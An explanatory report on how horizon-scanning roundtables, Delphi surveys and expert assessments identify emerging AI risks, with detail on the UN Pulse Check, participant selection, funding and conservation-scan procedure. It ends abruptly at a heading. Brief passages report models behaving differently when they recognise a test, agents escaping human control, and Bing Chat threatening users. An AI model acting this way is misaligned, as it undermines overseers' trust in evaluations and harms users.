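# Horizon-scanning roundtables in international AI governance: how expert meetings identify emerging risks, and the limits of what they can deliver

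## What a horizon-scanning roundtable is and why AI governance uses it

A horizon-scanning roundtable is a meeting at which invited experts try to name problems that few people yet recognise but that could matter later. A recent scan is *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General. The Board drew on 192 scientists and technologists, who considered where science would affect the UN's work over the next twelve months and the next five years. The first key message concerned artificial intelligence, which they saw turning from a set of separate tools into infrastructure for research, government and health services.

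Governments, international bodies, think tanks and universities hold many such exercises on AI, usually before any rule exists for the problem they are discussing. Organisers use the terms for these exercises loosely, but the terms need to be distinguished because each activity produces a different kind of result.

### Scanning, foresight, roundtables, Delphi studies and assessments

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of issues that few people yet recognise but that could matter later. It is one part of foresight, the wider family of methods for thinking about possible futures. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) describes the cycle that a European Commission advisory forum settled on: gather information, make sense of it, select priorities, implement. Scanning comes at the start, and Cuhls, a foresight researcher, holds that it involves no debate or strategy.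 Its findings stay vague until somebody does the remaining work for a particular client. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* covers more of this cycle, moving from possible futures to ten policy priorities. These include clearer liability rules and AI "red lines", meaning uses or capabilities that governments would prohibit outright.

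An expert roundtable is a meeting where invited specialists and officials discuss a set question. It usually produces a written record but cannot bind anyone. At the 2025 Athens Roundtable, participants discussed where AI capabilities were heading and how well national policies fitted together. The Future Society, the non-profit that convenes it, reported that participants thought AI risks were materialising faster than the capacity to prevent or respond to them. Under Cuhls's definitions, a horizon-scanning roundtable is a hybrid because it both gathers signals and begins to interpret them.

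The Delphi method replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Experts give anonymous ratings over repeated rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run between September and November 2025, that 214 of 272 experts completed. A newer, related method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), lets experts argue with one another directly. According to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the protocol drops the focus on consensus. Instead, participants defend their estimates in a workshop, then submit final figures anonymously for a facilitator to combine.

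In a scientific assessment, a mandated group of experts reviews existing evidence under published procedures. The main AI example is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report synthesises research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.

One organisation may use several of these activities. The Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) covers the UN programme behind the Scientific Advisory Board. It describes both a yearly scan prepared for senior UN leaders and expert roundtables that inform the Board's short science briefs. One 2025 brief was about the verification of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

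### What a scan looks for

In the annual global conservation scans, organisers ask for issues that are novel, plausible and potentially high-impact. Problems that are already widely worked on do not count as novel, so a good scan may leave out the most serious risk in its field. An issue can be plausible even if the evidence for it is thin, but its possible effects must be large enough to deserve an official's attention.

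Other practitioners define horizon scanning more broadly. The European Commission's definition, which Cuhls quotes, includes trends and persistent problems alongside "matters at the margins of current thinking that challenge past assumptions". The UN Scientific Advisory Board in effect followed this broader usage in 2026. The main concerns in its scan included regulatory lag, unequal access and misuse of data, which were familiar to anyone who had followed AI policy. The scan is useful for showing what scientists want UN leaders to attend to, but it offers few surprises.

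Scans also differ in how open the search is. CSER separates exploratory scanning, in which people look for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, in which they look for further signs that an issue they have already picked is emerging. Practitioners call the earliest signs weak signals, meaning incomplete evidence that something may be changing. One laboratory's observation that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test would once have been a weak signal, but it no longer is, because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

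Forecasters, unlike horizon scanners, start with a stated event and estimate its probability. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Horizon scans are one source of the questions that forecasters answer. Scanners themselves use few numbers. CSER's researchers tend to use them only to estimate when an issue might emerge and how urgently it needs research.

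A scientific assessment depends on existing work, so a panel has little to review on an issue covered by only two preprints. The distinction between assessment and horizon scanning is less clear in AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and for some of these the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

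The Delphi study of 272 experts collected judgements about known AI risks. It was not a forecast, and the experts did not search for new risks as they would in a horizon scan. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The 24 risks came from an existing taxonomy, which its compilers had condensed from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks, so a danger missing from all 74 had little chance of appearing.

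### The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's problem

The case for meeting before strong evidence is available rests on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

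Rules based on training compute illustrate the first danger. Some current approaches decide which models need closer risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since obtained large gains by letting trained models use more computing power while they answer, and a threshold based on training compute may miss those gains entirely.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older form of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. His best-known wording, quoted on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would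 cause.

The two versions differ on the consequences of delay. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with the harm that happens in the meantime, while Collingridge is also concerned with losing the means of control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives a largely political explanation for this loss: people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct control. If that is right, waiting for better evidence on AI can make it harder to control, even if nobody gets hurt in the meantime.

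A horizon scan attempts to learn more about risks earlier, but this addresses only half of Collingridge's problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars who cite the dilemma seldom engage deeply with the rest of his argument. His remedies included keeping several technical options open, making decisions easy to correct, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts, none of which requires an accurate picture of the future. A roundtable therefore gets closer to addressing the other half of the problem if it also asks which present choices will be hard to reverse.

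### Why AI makes expert meetings attractive

The most obvious reason to use roundtables is speed. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A convenor can bring twenty specialists together far sooner.

Much of the relevant knowledge is also private. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. Officials cannot read about these things in journals, but they can invite people who know about them, and some of those people may speak more freely in a closed meeting than their employers do in print. However, company staff don't have to disclose anything and can choose what to leave out.

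Officials also have no agreed measurements to rely on. Many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, do not measure the ability they are meant to. Good results before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries can often hold a system to a numerical reliability threshold, but no equivalent exists yet for AI. Structured expert judgement fills part of this gap, though it is a poor substitute where a good test exists.

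When the UN (2026) released the Preliminary Report of its scientific panel on AI in July, it described governments as "making consequential decisions about AI under great uncertainty".

### From RAND to the OECD

The methods are much older than the worry about AI. RAND, an American research institute with roots in postwar military planning, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s, according to CSER. A facilitator circulated an anonymous summary after each round, and experts with extreme answers had to justify them. The organisers hoped the group would converge on a better judgement.

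Governments later set up permanent scanning units, such as Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme and Canada's Policy Horizons. British departments began coordinating their scanning more closely after an official review in 2013. Some of this work is closer to surveillance than to discussion. Since 2006 the Australian government has used a web-based system that collects early reports of animal and plant disease. Analysts using it learned of oyster herpes at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an affected French farm. They searched further and found that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The finding could lead directly to a rule because the government that did the scanning also controlled the border. AI roundtables seldom have a sponsor with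 that much power over what they discuss.

Conservation scientists began annual global scans in 2009. Participants propose, score and debate issues until about fifteen remain. CSER's researchers used related techniques in public health and biological engineering, and those techniques also influenced the centre's work on the malicious use of AI.

In an early official example in AI, the OECD held a closed workshop on 20 October 2022, some weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The notes appeared in 2023. The OECD's AI and strategic foresight units invited eleven outside experts from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. The experts agreed that an important milestone would come when developers combined foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) with reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and let the result act directly on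 the world, for example through the internet. Such agents could do useful work but could also depart from their users' intentions. The risks the experts named included AI in cyber weapons, mass persuasion, the displacement of well-paid workers such as programmers, unreliable systems in chemical or nuclear plants, and a decline in the quality of online data as models train on one another's output.

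Much of this has held up. Bengio and colleagues, writing a little over three years later, treat AI agents as an established class of system and report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use AI in their operations. The workshop was less impressive as horizon scanning in the strict sense, since several guests already worked on AI risk. It contributed an official record of expert agreement that critical risks from AI, possibly existential ones, "merit the attention of governments".

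The group was also narrow, since all eleven guests worked for organisations based in the United States or Britain. The OECD called the session an initial scoping discussion, with broader input to follow. Four of the guests (Jess Whittlestone, Helen Toner, Ben Garfinkel and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh) were also informal reviewers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the Delphi study. When successive exercises identify the same risks, it is partly because some of the same people took part.

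### Who attends and what they may repeat

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, track 2 talks are between private experts, and track 1.5 talks include both. An official's remarks in a track 1 meeting can commit a state, whereas professors in a track 2 meeting speak only for themselves and can try out ideas that a government would have to disown. The OECD workshop was closest to track 1.5, because international civil servants met with private experts, but no national government had a delegate there.

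The session ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The OECD published a list of attendees but did not say which guest expressed which view. Readers therefore know that staff of three leading AI companies attended, but not whether they backed the call for governments to mitigate "excessive power concentration in AI" or stayed silent.

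### What a meeting can produce

A roundtable cannot bind anyone, so its value depends on what it produces. The simplest product is a list of risks, such as the one in the OECD's notes.

How risks rank can depend on the measure used. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, equally severe on average, at 3.49 out of 5. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

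A meeting may also produce a shared text, and who endorses it matters more than how it is worded. A chair issues a chair's summary on their own authority, without needing the participants' endorsement, whereas a consensus statement is endorsed by its named signatories. Some groups write a research agenda instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to set out open questions for people who try to quantify AI risk.

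Working relationships are the fourth product and the hardest to observe from outside. The Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme tried to count them and recorded 26 connections between scientific institutions and UN country teams in 2025, against a target of 24. The count shows that introductions took place, but a yearly reporting cycle is too short to find out whether the contacts help when a problem arises.

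## Setting the question and choosing the participants

Before a roundtable meets, its organisers choose the subject, how far ahead to look, whose losses count as a risk, who pays and whom to invite. Each option has some merit, and each makes some findings more likely than others.

### The subject

The British government limited its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to the safety risks of frontier AI. The narrow subject suited a two-day meeting of governments but left out much that worried other experts. According to the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good*, officials sought views on these issues separately, partly through a private roundtable with scholars from the humanities and social sciences.

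Twelve days before the summit, a consultation at St George's House in Windsor had a different scope. St George's House's *AI* (2024), the report of that meeting, covers working groups on misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities, and lawmaking and regulation. The organisers deliberately left out existential risk and bias, though they acknowledged that bias was relevant to the topics discussed. The report is useful partly because it discloses these exclusions on its first page. Without knowing about them, a reader comparing the records of the two meetings might conclude that the Windsor participants were not worried about catastrophe.

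A narrow subject lets a convenor invite the right specialists and get past generalities, but it prevents participants from reporting dangers outside that subject. A broad subject lets them raise such dangers, but the discussion tends to drift towards whatever is in the news. According to Google DeepMind's *What We Learned*, generative AI dominated many of the conversations at roundtables the company ran with outside organisations in 2023, although many of the debates applied to AI more widely.

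Pre-reading also narrows the subject. Google DeepMind's staff found that the papers they sent out strongly influenced how participants framed the discussion. They still thought the papers were necessary, because an expert on education or food security may know little about AI. If an organiser sends out a list of risks in advance, participants will probably name many of the same risks.

### The time horizon

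The UN's 2024 Pulse Check asked experts about the next 18 months, while Saeri and colleagues asked theirs about five years. With a short horizon, participants can reason from systems they have already used, officials can act on the answer within a budget cycle, and the organisers can soon find out whether it was right. However, a short horizon favours harms already under way. An expert who takes a danger very seriously may still give it a low score because it depends on systems that nobody will release in time.

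A longer horizon lets participants consider such dangers properly, but their answers may vary too widely to be useful. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. They asked for the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Officials can learn from this that the profession takes the possibility seriously, but they learn very little about how likely it is.

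Setting a long horizon also doesn't guarantee that participants will think far ahead. At a 2023 roundtable that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with Google DeepMind, participants complained that most debates about the future of AI start from current products such as chatbots. Google DeepMind's staff noticed that groups sometimes agreed more easily about existing problems than about future ones. In other sessions, participants discussed future institutions without explaining how they would come about.

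One partial remedy is to ask the same people about the same risks over two time horizons, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board did with twelve months and five years. If a risk ranks low at one year and high at five, readers can see that the difference comes from the horizon.

### A risk to whom

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents about threats to US national security. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three threats for 72% of them, automated disinformation for 51%, and cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI for 39% each. The question suited the respondents, nearly half of whom had worked in the Defense Department, but it was less suited to identifying harms that a US agency might do to people abroad, or that a lawful American product might do to its users.

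The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group that the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, started from the people who might suffer. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), asks who is vulnerable, where they are and who should be accountable, and calls a complete list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand". It sorts risks by whether they fall on individuals, on politics and society, on the economy or on the environment. This approach can pick up problems that a category such as "misuse" would hide, for example what years of exposure to AI products do to a child's self-image. It may do less well with a danger that threatens everyone at once, because no particular group stands out as the victim.

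Organisers also have to decide whether a missed benefit counts as a risk. The Advisory Body listed the underuse of AI among its economic risks, but it commissioned separate surveys on harms and benefits. Separate surveys are easier to answer, but respondents never have to say whether a given benefit is worth a given harm, which is often the decision a government faces.

### How the UN ran the Pulse Check

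The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology conducted the AI Risk Global Pulse Check for the Advisory Body from 13 to 25 May 2024. Staff built the invitation list from their own networks and those of the Advisory Body, including people who had joined its "deep dives" on subjects such as education, health, and peace and security. While the survey was open, they used regional networks and referrals from early respondents to invite more people, particularly from regions that often have little voice in discussions of AI. In all, 348 experts from 68 countries replied in a personal capacity.

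The respondents first said whether they expected AI development and AI adoption to speed up or slow down. They then rated their concern, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that "existing or new" harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They gave ratings for AI harms overall and for 14 example areas. In open questions, they could name emerging trends and the groups they feared for.

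The organisers asked experts to rate worsening, not severity, so an expert who thought mass surveillance was already terrible but stable could honestly answer 1. They also treated old and new harms alike. The United Nations has called the Pulse Check the most comprehensive global horizon scan of AI risks to date, but its 14 ratings contain little information about which risks are new. Horizon scanning in the strict sense took place in the open questions.

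### What the experts answered

Among respondents, 74% expected the technical development of AI to accelerate and 89% expected its adoption to do so. 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms would get substantially worse within 18 months. Half said their concern had risen in the previous three months, and hardly anyone said it had fallen.

Damage to information integrity, for example through disinformation or impersonation, worried the most people, with 78% concerned or very concerned. States' use of AI in armed conflict followed at 75%, then inequality arising from who controls AI (74%), malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors (72%), discrimination (67%), and state uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance (65%).

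A majority expressed this level of concern about 12 of the 14 areas. The exceptions were unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, such as an agent escaping human control, and unintended interactions among several systems, such as trading programs that set off a crash. Even so, one in six of the people who were very concerned about unintended harms wrote that AI agents would be among the most surprising or significant influences on risk by 2025. Horizon scans exist to collect minority views like this one, which averages conceal.

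The UN compared answers from nationals of the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, with everyone else's. Non-WEOG respondents were more concerned in 12 of the 14 areas. The largest gap was over inaccurate information from AI in critical fields such as medicine, which they rated 3.88 against 3.53 among WEOG nationals. They were also more concerned about unintended autonomous actions, at 3.28 against 2.95, so worry about runaway AI was not peculiar to Western respondents.

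Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas. The difference was 0.05 for malicious use by non-state actors, but it reached 0.63 for human rights violations (4.12 for women, 3.49 for men) and 0.60 for discrimination (4.21 and 3.61).

Technical background mattered much less. The 127 respondents who reported expertise in training or developing AI were slightly less concerned than average in most areas. They differed most from the average on environmental harm, by 0.19 points. Their overall concern averaged 3.95, compared with 4.00 for everyone else.

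These characteristics overlap, so a choice about one affects another. About 43% of the men reported technical expertise, but only 28% of the women did, so an organiser who adds engineers will probably add men. Respondents from outside the UN's Western European and Others Group were more likely to work in government or universities and less likely to work in industry, so part of the regional gap may be a gap between sectors.

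### How the mix of experts changes the top risk

The average ratings for the two leading risks were as follows.

| Respondents | Number | Information integrity | State use in armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEOG | 175 | 4.28 | 4.03 |
| All others | 173 | 4.13 | 4.20 |
| Africa | 67 | 4.23 | 4.45 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 4.13 | 3.93 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 4.03 | 4.43 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 3.85 | 3.69 |
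| Women | 155 | 4.43 | 4.20 |
| Men | 191 | 4.02 | 4.05 |

WEOG respondents put information integrity first, and the others as a group put armed conflict first. The winner in the whole sample therefore depends on how many of each the organisers recruit. Let *w* be the share of WEOG respondents, and suppose that each group's averages stay the same. The overall averages are then:

- Information integrity: 4.28*w* + 4.13(1 − *w*) = 4.13 + 0.15*w*
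- Armed conflict: 4.03*w* + 4.20(1 − *w*) = 4.20 − 0.17*w*

Armed conflict leads when 4.20 − 0.17*w* is greater than 4.13 + 0.15*w*, which simplifies to 0.07 > 0.32*w*, so *w* must be below about 22%. In the actual sample *w* was 50%, and information integrity led by about 4.21 to 4.11.

A WEOG share below 22% would not be unusual for a UN exercise, since the group has 29 of the 193 member states, or 15%. At 15%, armed conflict would rank first, though only by 4.17 to 4.15.

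This calculation assumes that the mix within the other group stays constant, which matters because the regions in the table had different priorities. African and Latin American experts put armed conflict well ahead, whereas Asia-Pacific experts agreed with WEOG that information integrity came first. If the organisers weighted all five regions by their number of member states, armed conflict would still lead, by 4.15 to 4.13. If they weighted them by population, information integrity would lead again, because more than half of the world's people live in the Asia-Pacific group. Both schemes reduce WEOG's weight, and both could be defended as fair.

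Gender has a similar effect. Men narrowly ranked armed conflict first, while women ranked information integrity first by a wide margin. By the same algebra, armed conflict leads if 0.03 > 0.26*f*, where *f* is the share of women among the respondents. This means fewer than about 12% can be women, or roughly one woman in a meeting of ten.

None of these small leads deserves much confidence. Ratings of the leading risks spread by roughly one point around their average, so two random samples of 175 people could easily differ by 0.2 even if their populations held identical views. The gaps of 0.15 and 0.17 between WEOG and the others are smaller than that. The Pulse Check supports the finding that experts in most places rated both risks highly, but it doesn't show which one is the world's top AI risk. The UN's published breakdown of ratings by region, gender and expertise is more useful than the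 single ranking.

The near-even split between WEOG and other respondents is by nationality. By residence, WEOG's share was 57%, because 38 nationals of other regions lived in WEOG countries and only 15 WEOG nationals lived elsewhere. Staff classified most dual nationals by the nationality that matched their country of residence, and the other nine by whichever of their nationalities was less common in the sample. A Kenyan researcher in London may know a lot about Kenya, which is a reason to count by nationality, but this method also counts as African some people whose colleagues, funders and daily news are British.

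### Who replies

Organisers choose whom to invite, but most of those invited may not take part. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% led to a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations, offered $150 for a completed questionnaire and received 111 (32%). For its survey on the benefits of AI, the UN invited more than 1,000 people and received about 120 replies. The UN gave no invitation total for the Pulse Check, so outsiders cannot calculate its response rate.

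People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about its harms, which would raise the Pulse Check's 71%. Nobody has measured this effect. Organisers could estimate it roughly by asking a few non-respondents one or two of the questions by telephone.

Referrals bring their own bias, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. But an office in New York may have no other quick way to find a specialist in a country where it knows nobody. Both the UN and IST used referrals. In their foreword to the IST survey, the retired US general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive Philip Reiner wrote that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, so one drawn from the same circle only measures that circle's views more precisely. The survey's methods chapter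 more carefully describes the participants as a convenience sample, meaning the people IST could reach.

### Small groups and broad ones

CSET's 2023 roundtable with Google DeepMind had ten participants. *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), from the US government laboratory PNNL, lists them by name, and they included PNNL's chief AI scientist. A group of ten can follow a technical argument to the end, and anyone who doesn't understand a claim can ask the person who made it. Trust is also easier to establish, and a specialist may admit to being unsure. A large survey about a new danger that perhaps thirty people in the world understand mostly collects guesses.

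Such a group is vulnerable to bias because each participant makes up a tenth of the meeting, and the convenor usually chooses them from personal contacts. Two of the ten, Helen Toner and Jess Whittlestone, had also been among the eleven guests at the OECD's 2022 workshop. Choosing by reputation is not neutral either. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that men and English speakers from a handful of countries dominate AI research. They give the example of fairness, which Western researchers often discuss in terms of race and gender. In India, caste, religion and 22 official languages matter too, and a panel of the most-cited researchers might never mention them.

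Inviting participants from many countries is partly a matter of fairness. The Advisory Body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of the seven non-UN international AI governance initiatives it examined. Including them also adds knowledge. Without the 67 African respondents, the UN would not have learned that African experts rated armed conflict above every other risk.

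Comparing groups takes more people than organisers tend to expect. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error on a group's average is roughly 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the group. The margin is 0.15 for the 175 WEOG respondents, 0.37 for the 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 0.55 for the 13 from Eastern Europe, whose results the UN told readers to treat with caution. An organiser who wants each region's average to within 0.2 needs about 100 people from each, or 500 in all. Even then, the formula assumes random selection, which no exercise of this kind achieves. Broad surveys also leave no room for conversation, so nobody could ask Pulse Check respondents what they meant by a rating of 4.

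Organisers should choose participants based on what they intend to claim. Ten specialists can credibly report that a particular capability is approaching and explain why, but they cannot establish what "experts worldwide" fear. A survey of 348 people is poorly suited to working out how a new kind of failure would happen.

Officials know which powers a ministry already has, and they can pass findings to someone who may act on them. But they also bring their department's priorities, and other guests may speak less freely in front of a regulator. The UN asked Pulse Check respondents for their personal views, which reduces an employer's influence but does not remove it.

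### Who convenes and who pays

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported and partnered in the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). In October 2025, six months before anyone answered the survey, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) named the partner and the subjects: artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, and a catastrophic loss of control. That same month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

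This does not show that the funder influenced the answers. IST wrote the questions with outside advisers, including the Forecasting Research Institute, and published its methods and its funder's name. But a funder can also influence the choice of subject. A long survey about loss of control will produce many findings on that subject, and newspapers will report them. Still, without the Future of Life Institute's funding there might have been no survey, and IST found no earlier public data on national security practitioners' views on these questions.

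The UN has a wider reach than a think tank and more standing with governments that distrust Western institutions. But its Advisory Body also drew on donor money, since its terms of reference provided for voluntary contributions from outside the regular UN budget.

Companies also convene roundtables. According to Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI*, the company co-designed and delivered nine in 2023 with civil society organisations, and hoped the results would help policymakers shape AI regulation. The partners included Chatham House, the Royal Society of Arts and the British Science Association. Google DeepMind organised the series, two of its policy staff wrote the summary, and it sponsored an accompanying exhibition. Its account does not state who paid for each roundtable, so the company's control over the programme is clearer than its share of the costs.

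Google's *Supporting AI Innovation* describes the Digital Futures Project, through which the company organises meetings of experts and its charitable arm, Google.org, gives grants to think tanks and universities. Google hopes the work will help shape "global, pro-innovation frameworks". A think tank can do honest work with such a grant, but readers should know about it, particularly when the think tank's roundtable concludes that regulation should wait.

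Google DeepMind gave up some control by letting its partner organisations lead the design of the sessions. The company's staff believed that this produced a more varied group and a richer discussion than they could have achieved alone, but they noted that a single convenor might have made the roundtables more consistent and common themes easier to see. An organiser who wants to compare sessions should at least ask the same core questions in all of them.

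### What company staff bring

Developers see new capabilities first, so a scan without them may be months out of date. At the CSET roundtable, Google DeepMind's Matt Botvinick presented five ways in which developers were extending AI systems: handling several types of input, using tools, deeper reasoning and planning, larger memory, and more interaction between systems. The list was well chosen, and few outsiders could have drawn it up with the same authority in July 2023. But because CSET used it in its report, a company had set much of the agenda on risks from its own products.

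Four of the ten participants worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft, but the report was not obviously self-serving. It suggested that governments should encourage, or perhaps require, companies to test their systems and report dangerous capabilities. Other passages are harder to interpret. Several participants thought that industry might be carrying too much of the responsibility for managing risk, which could be a call for public oversight or a way for companies to share the blame. The report also raised the option of reducing liability for companies that disclose problems responsibly. This may be a sensible incentive, but companies also want it, and readers cannot tell who argued for it.

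According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, who in AI are often dominant companies with a stake in the result. Rapid innovation, unequal access to information and concentrated resources raise the risk of regulatory capture, in which special interests bend state action to their own ends. Cybersecurity Dive reported that national security experts in the IST survey also feared the US government's dependence on industry expertise left it open to capture.

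Interviewees in *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) described EU expert groups in which industry representatives helped draft the agendas of key events and were overrepresented in the vote on the year's priorities. In one group, company representatives listened to the discussion but declined to answer questions. Selective disclosure by companies matters in AI too. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind this behaviour.

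Excluding companies altogether would not keep their interests out of the discussion. Casper and colleagues point to research finding that a large majority of computer science professors had at some point been funded or employed by big technology companies. They also examined an article by seventeen researchers. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* argued for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies. Five of the seventeen had for-profit industry affiliations that the article did not disclose, among them a vice president at Meta and several company founders. The researchers later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The argument might still be right, but an official could not have learned about these interests from the article.

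Organisers can therefore ask every participant, professors included, for current posts, shareholdings and recent funding, and publish the answers beside the list of names. The Chatham House rule need not prevent this if the participants agree. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* recommends inviting company staff as external experts when the group needs them, but not making them members. In a horizon scan, developers would present their evidence and take questions, then leave before the others score the risks. They could then no longer correct a mistaken score directly, but organisers can partly make up for this by letting the companies comment in writing on the draft.

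## Collecting, discussing and ranking the issues

The organisers have to turn the experts' knowledge into a short list of risks. If they simply ask for ideas in an open discussion, the first confident speaker tends to set the subject, junior participants hold back, and the group drifts towards dangers that everyone already knew about. Researchers have developed several procedures that make this less likely. The choice of procedure matters because the scoring rules, as well as the experts' knowledge, affect which risks rank highest.

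### The conservation scans, step by step

Horizon scanners in several other fields have borrowed the procedure that William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, and his colleagues use for their annual conservation scans. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) describe it in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* as a Delphi-style method that includes a workshop. About 25 people take part over several months. They need not be academics. Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014) list a British research council, several conservation charities and *WIRED* magazine among their affiliations in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*.

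Each participant first works alone, searching papers, reports, websites and conference programmes and asking people in their networks what they have noticed. They then email the facilitator short summaries of two to five issues that seem novel, plausible and potentially high-impact. Because people search separately and submit anonymously, nobody starts from somebody else's list, which guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea or number one hears. Asking people in their networks also extends the search well beyond the 25 people in the group.

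The facilitator then sends the whole collection, without names, to all participants, who score every issue privately. Removing the names reduces the influence of the proposers' status, and because participants can't see each other's scores, they can't go along with the majority. It also helps to ask participants whether they had heard of each issue before, so that the facilitator can remove the familiar ones. Sutherland and his colleagues have found that people drift towards well-known, important problems even when the organisers ask for new ones.

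The facilitator cuts the list to about twice the final number, so a scan that will publish 15 issues keeps about 30. Participants can then reconsider an issue that got a middling first score, perhaps because its summary was badly written.

Next, each participant investigates about five of the surviving issues, looking for evidence for and against each one. To guard against confirmation bias, participants do not investigate issues they proposed, since people tend to look for evidence that supports their own proposals. At least two or three people examine every issue. The facilitator usually picks people who are not specialists in the subject, because they have fewer preconceptions and the specialists will contribute what they know anyway.

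The group then meets and discusses the issues one by one. The proposers' names stay hidden, which makes it easier to say that an idea is old or weak. Participants often ask whether an issue is new or an old one in different words. CSER also suggests secretly asking a few participants to act as devil's advocates, since even a varied group can fall into groupthink.

Finally, everyone scores the issues again in private, so people can change their minds or keep their views without having to say so in front of colleagues. The 15 highest-scoring issues go forward, and a group member other than the proposer redrafts each one for publication.

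These safeguards are partial. In a small field, participants can often guess who wrote a summary. The facilitator decides which proposals are duplicates and may merge a specific danger into a vague one, so a record of every merger is useful. A persuasive speaker can still sway the second round of scoring. If organisers publish the scores from both rounds, readers can at least see how far the discussion changed the result.

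A scan can also start with more submissions. Polar scientists collected about 1,000 research questions online for a scan of Antarctic science, and 75 representatives narrowed them to 80 at a workshop. An open call reaches people the organisers have never met, but someone has to read every submission.

Software can also gather material, but Wintle and colleagues warn that news may reach the web late and that much useful information is behind paywalls or on internal networks. Keyword searches also require some idea of what to look for. Language models can reduce this problem by searching by meaning, but they are trained on published text, so their suggestions probably lean towards dangers that many people have already written about.

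The scores measure how well an issue fits a horizon scan, so deciding which issues to act on first is a separate task. Horizon scanners in conservation have done this in a follow-up exercise with policymakers and practitioners.

### Asking for a range as well as a number

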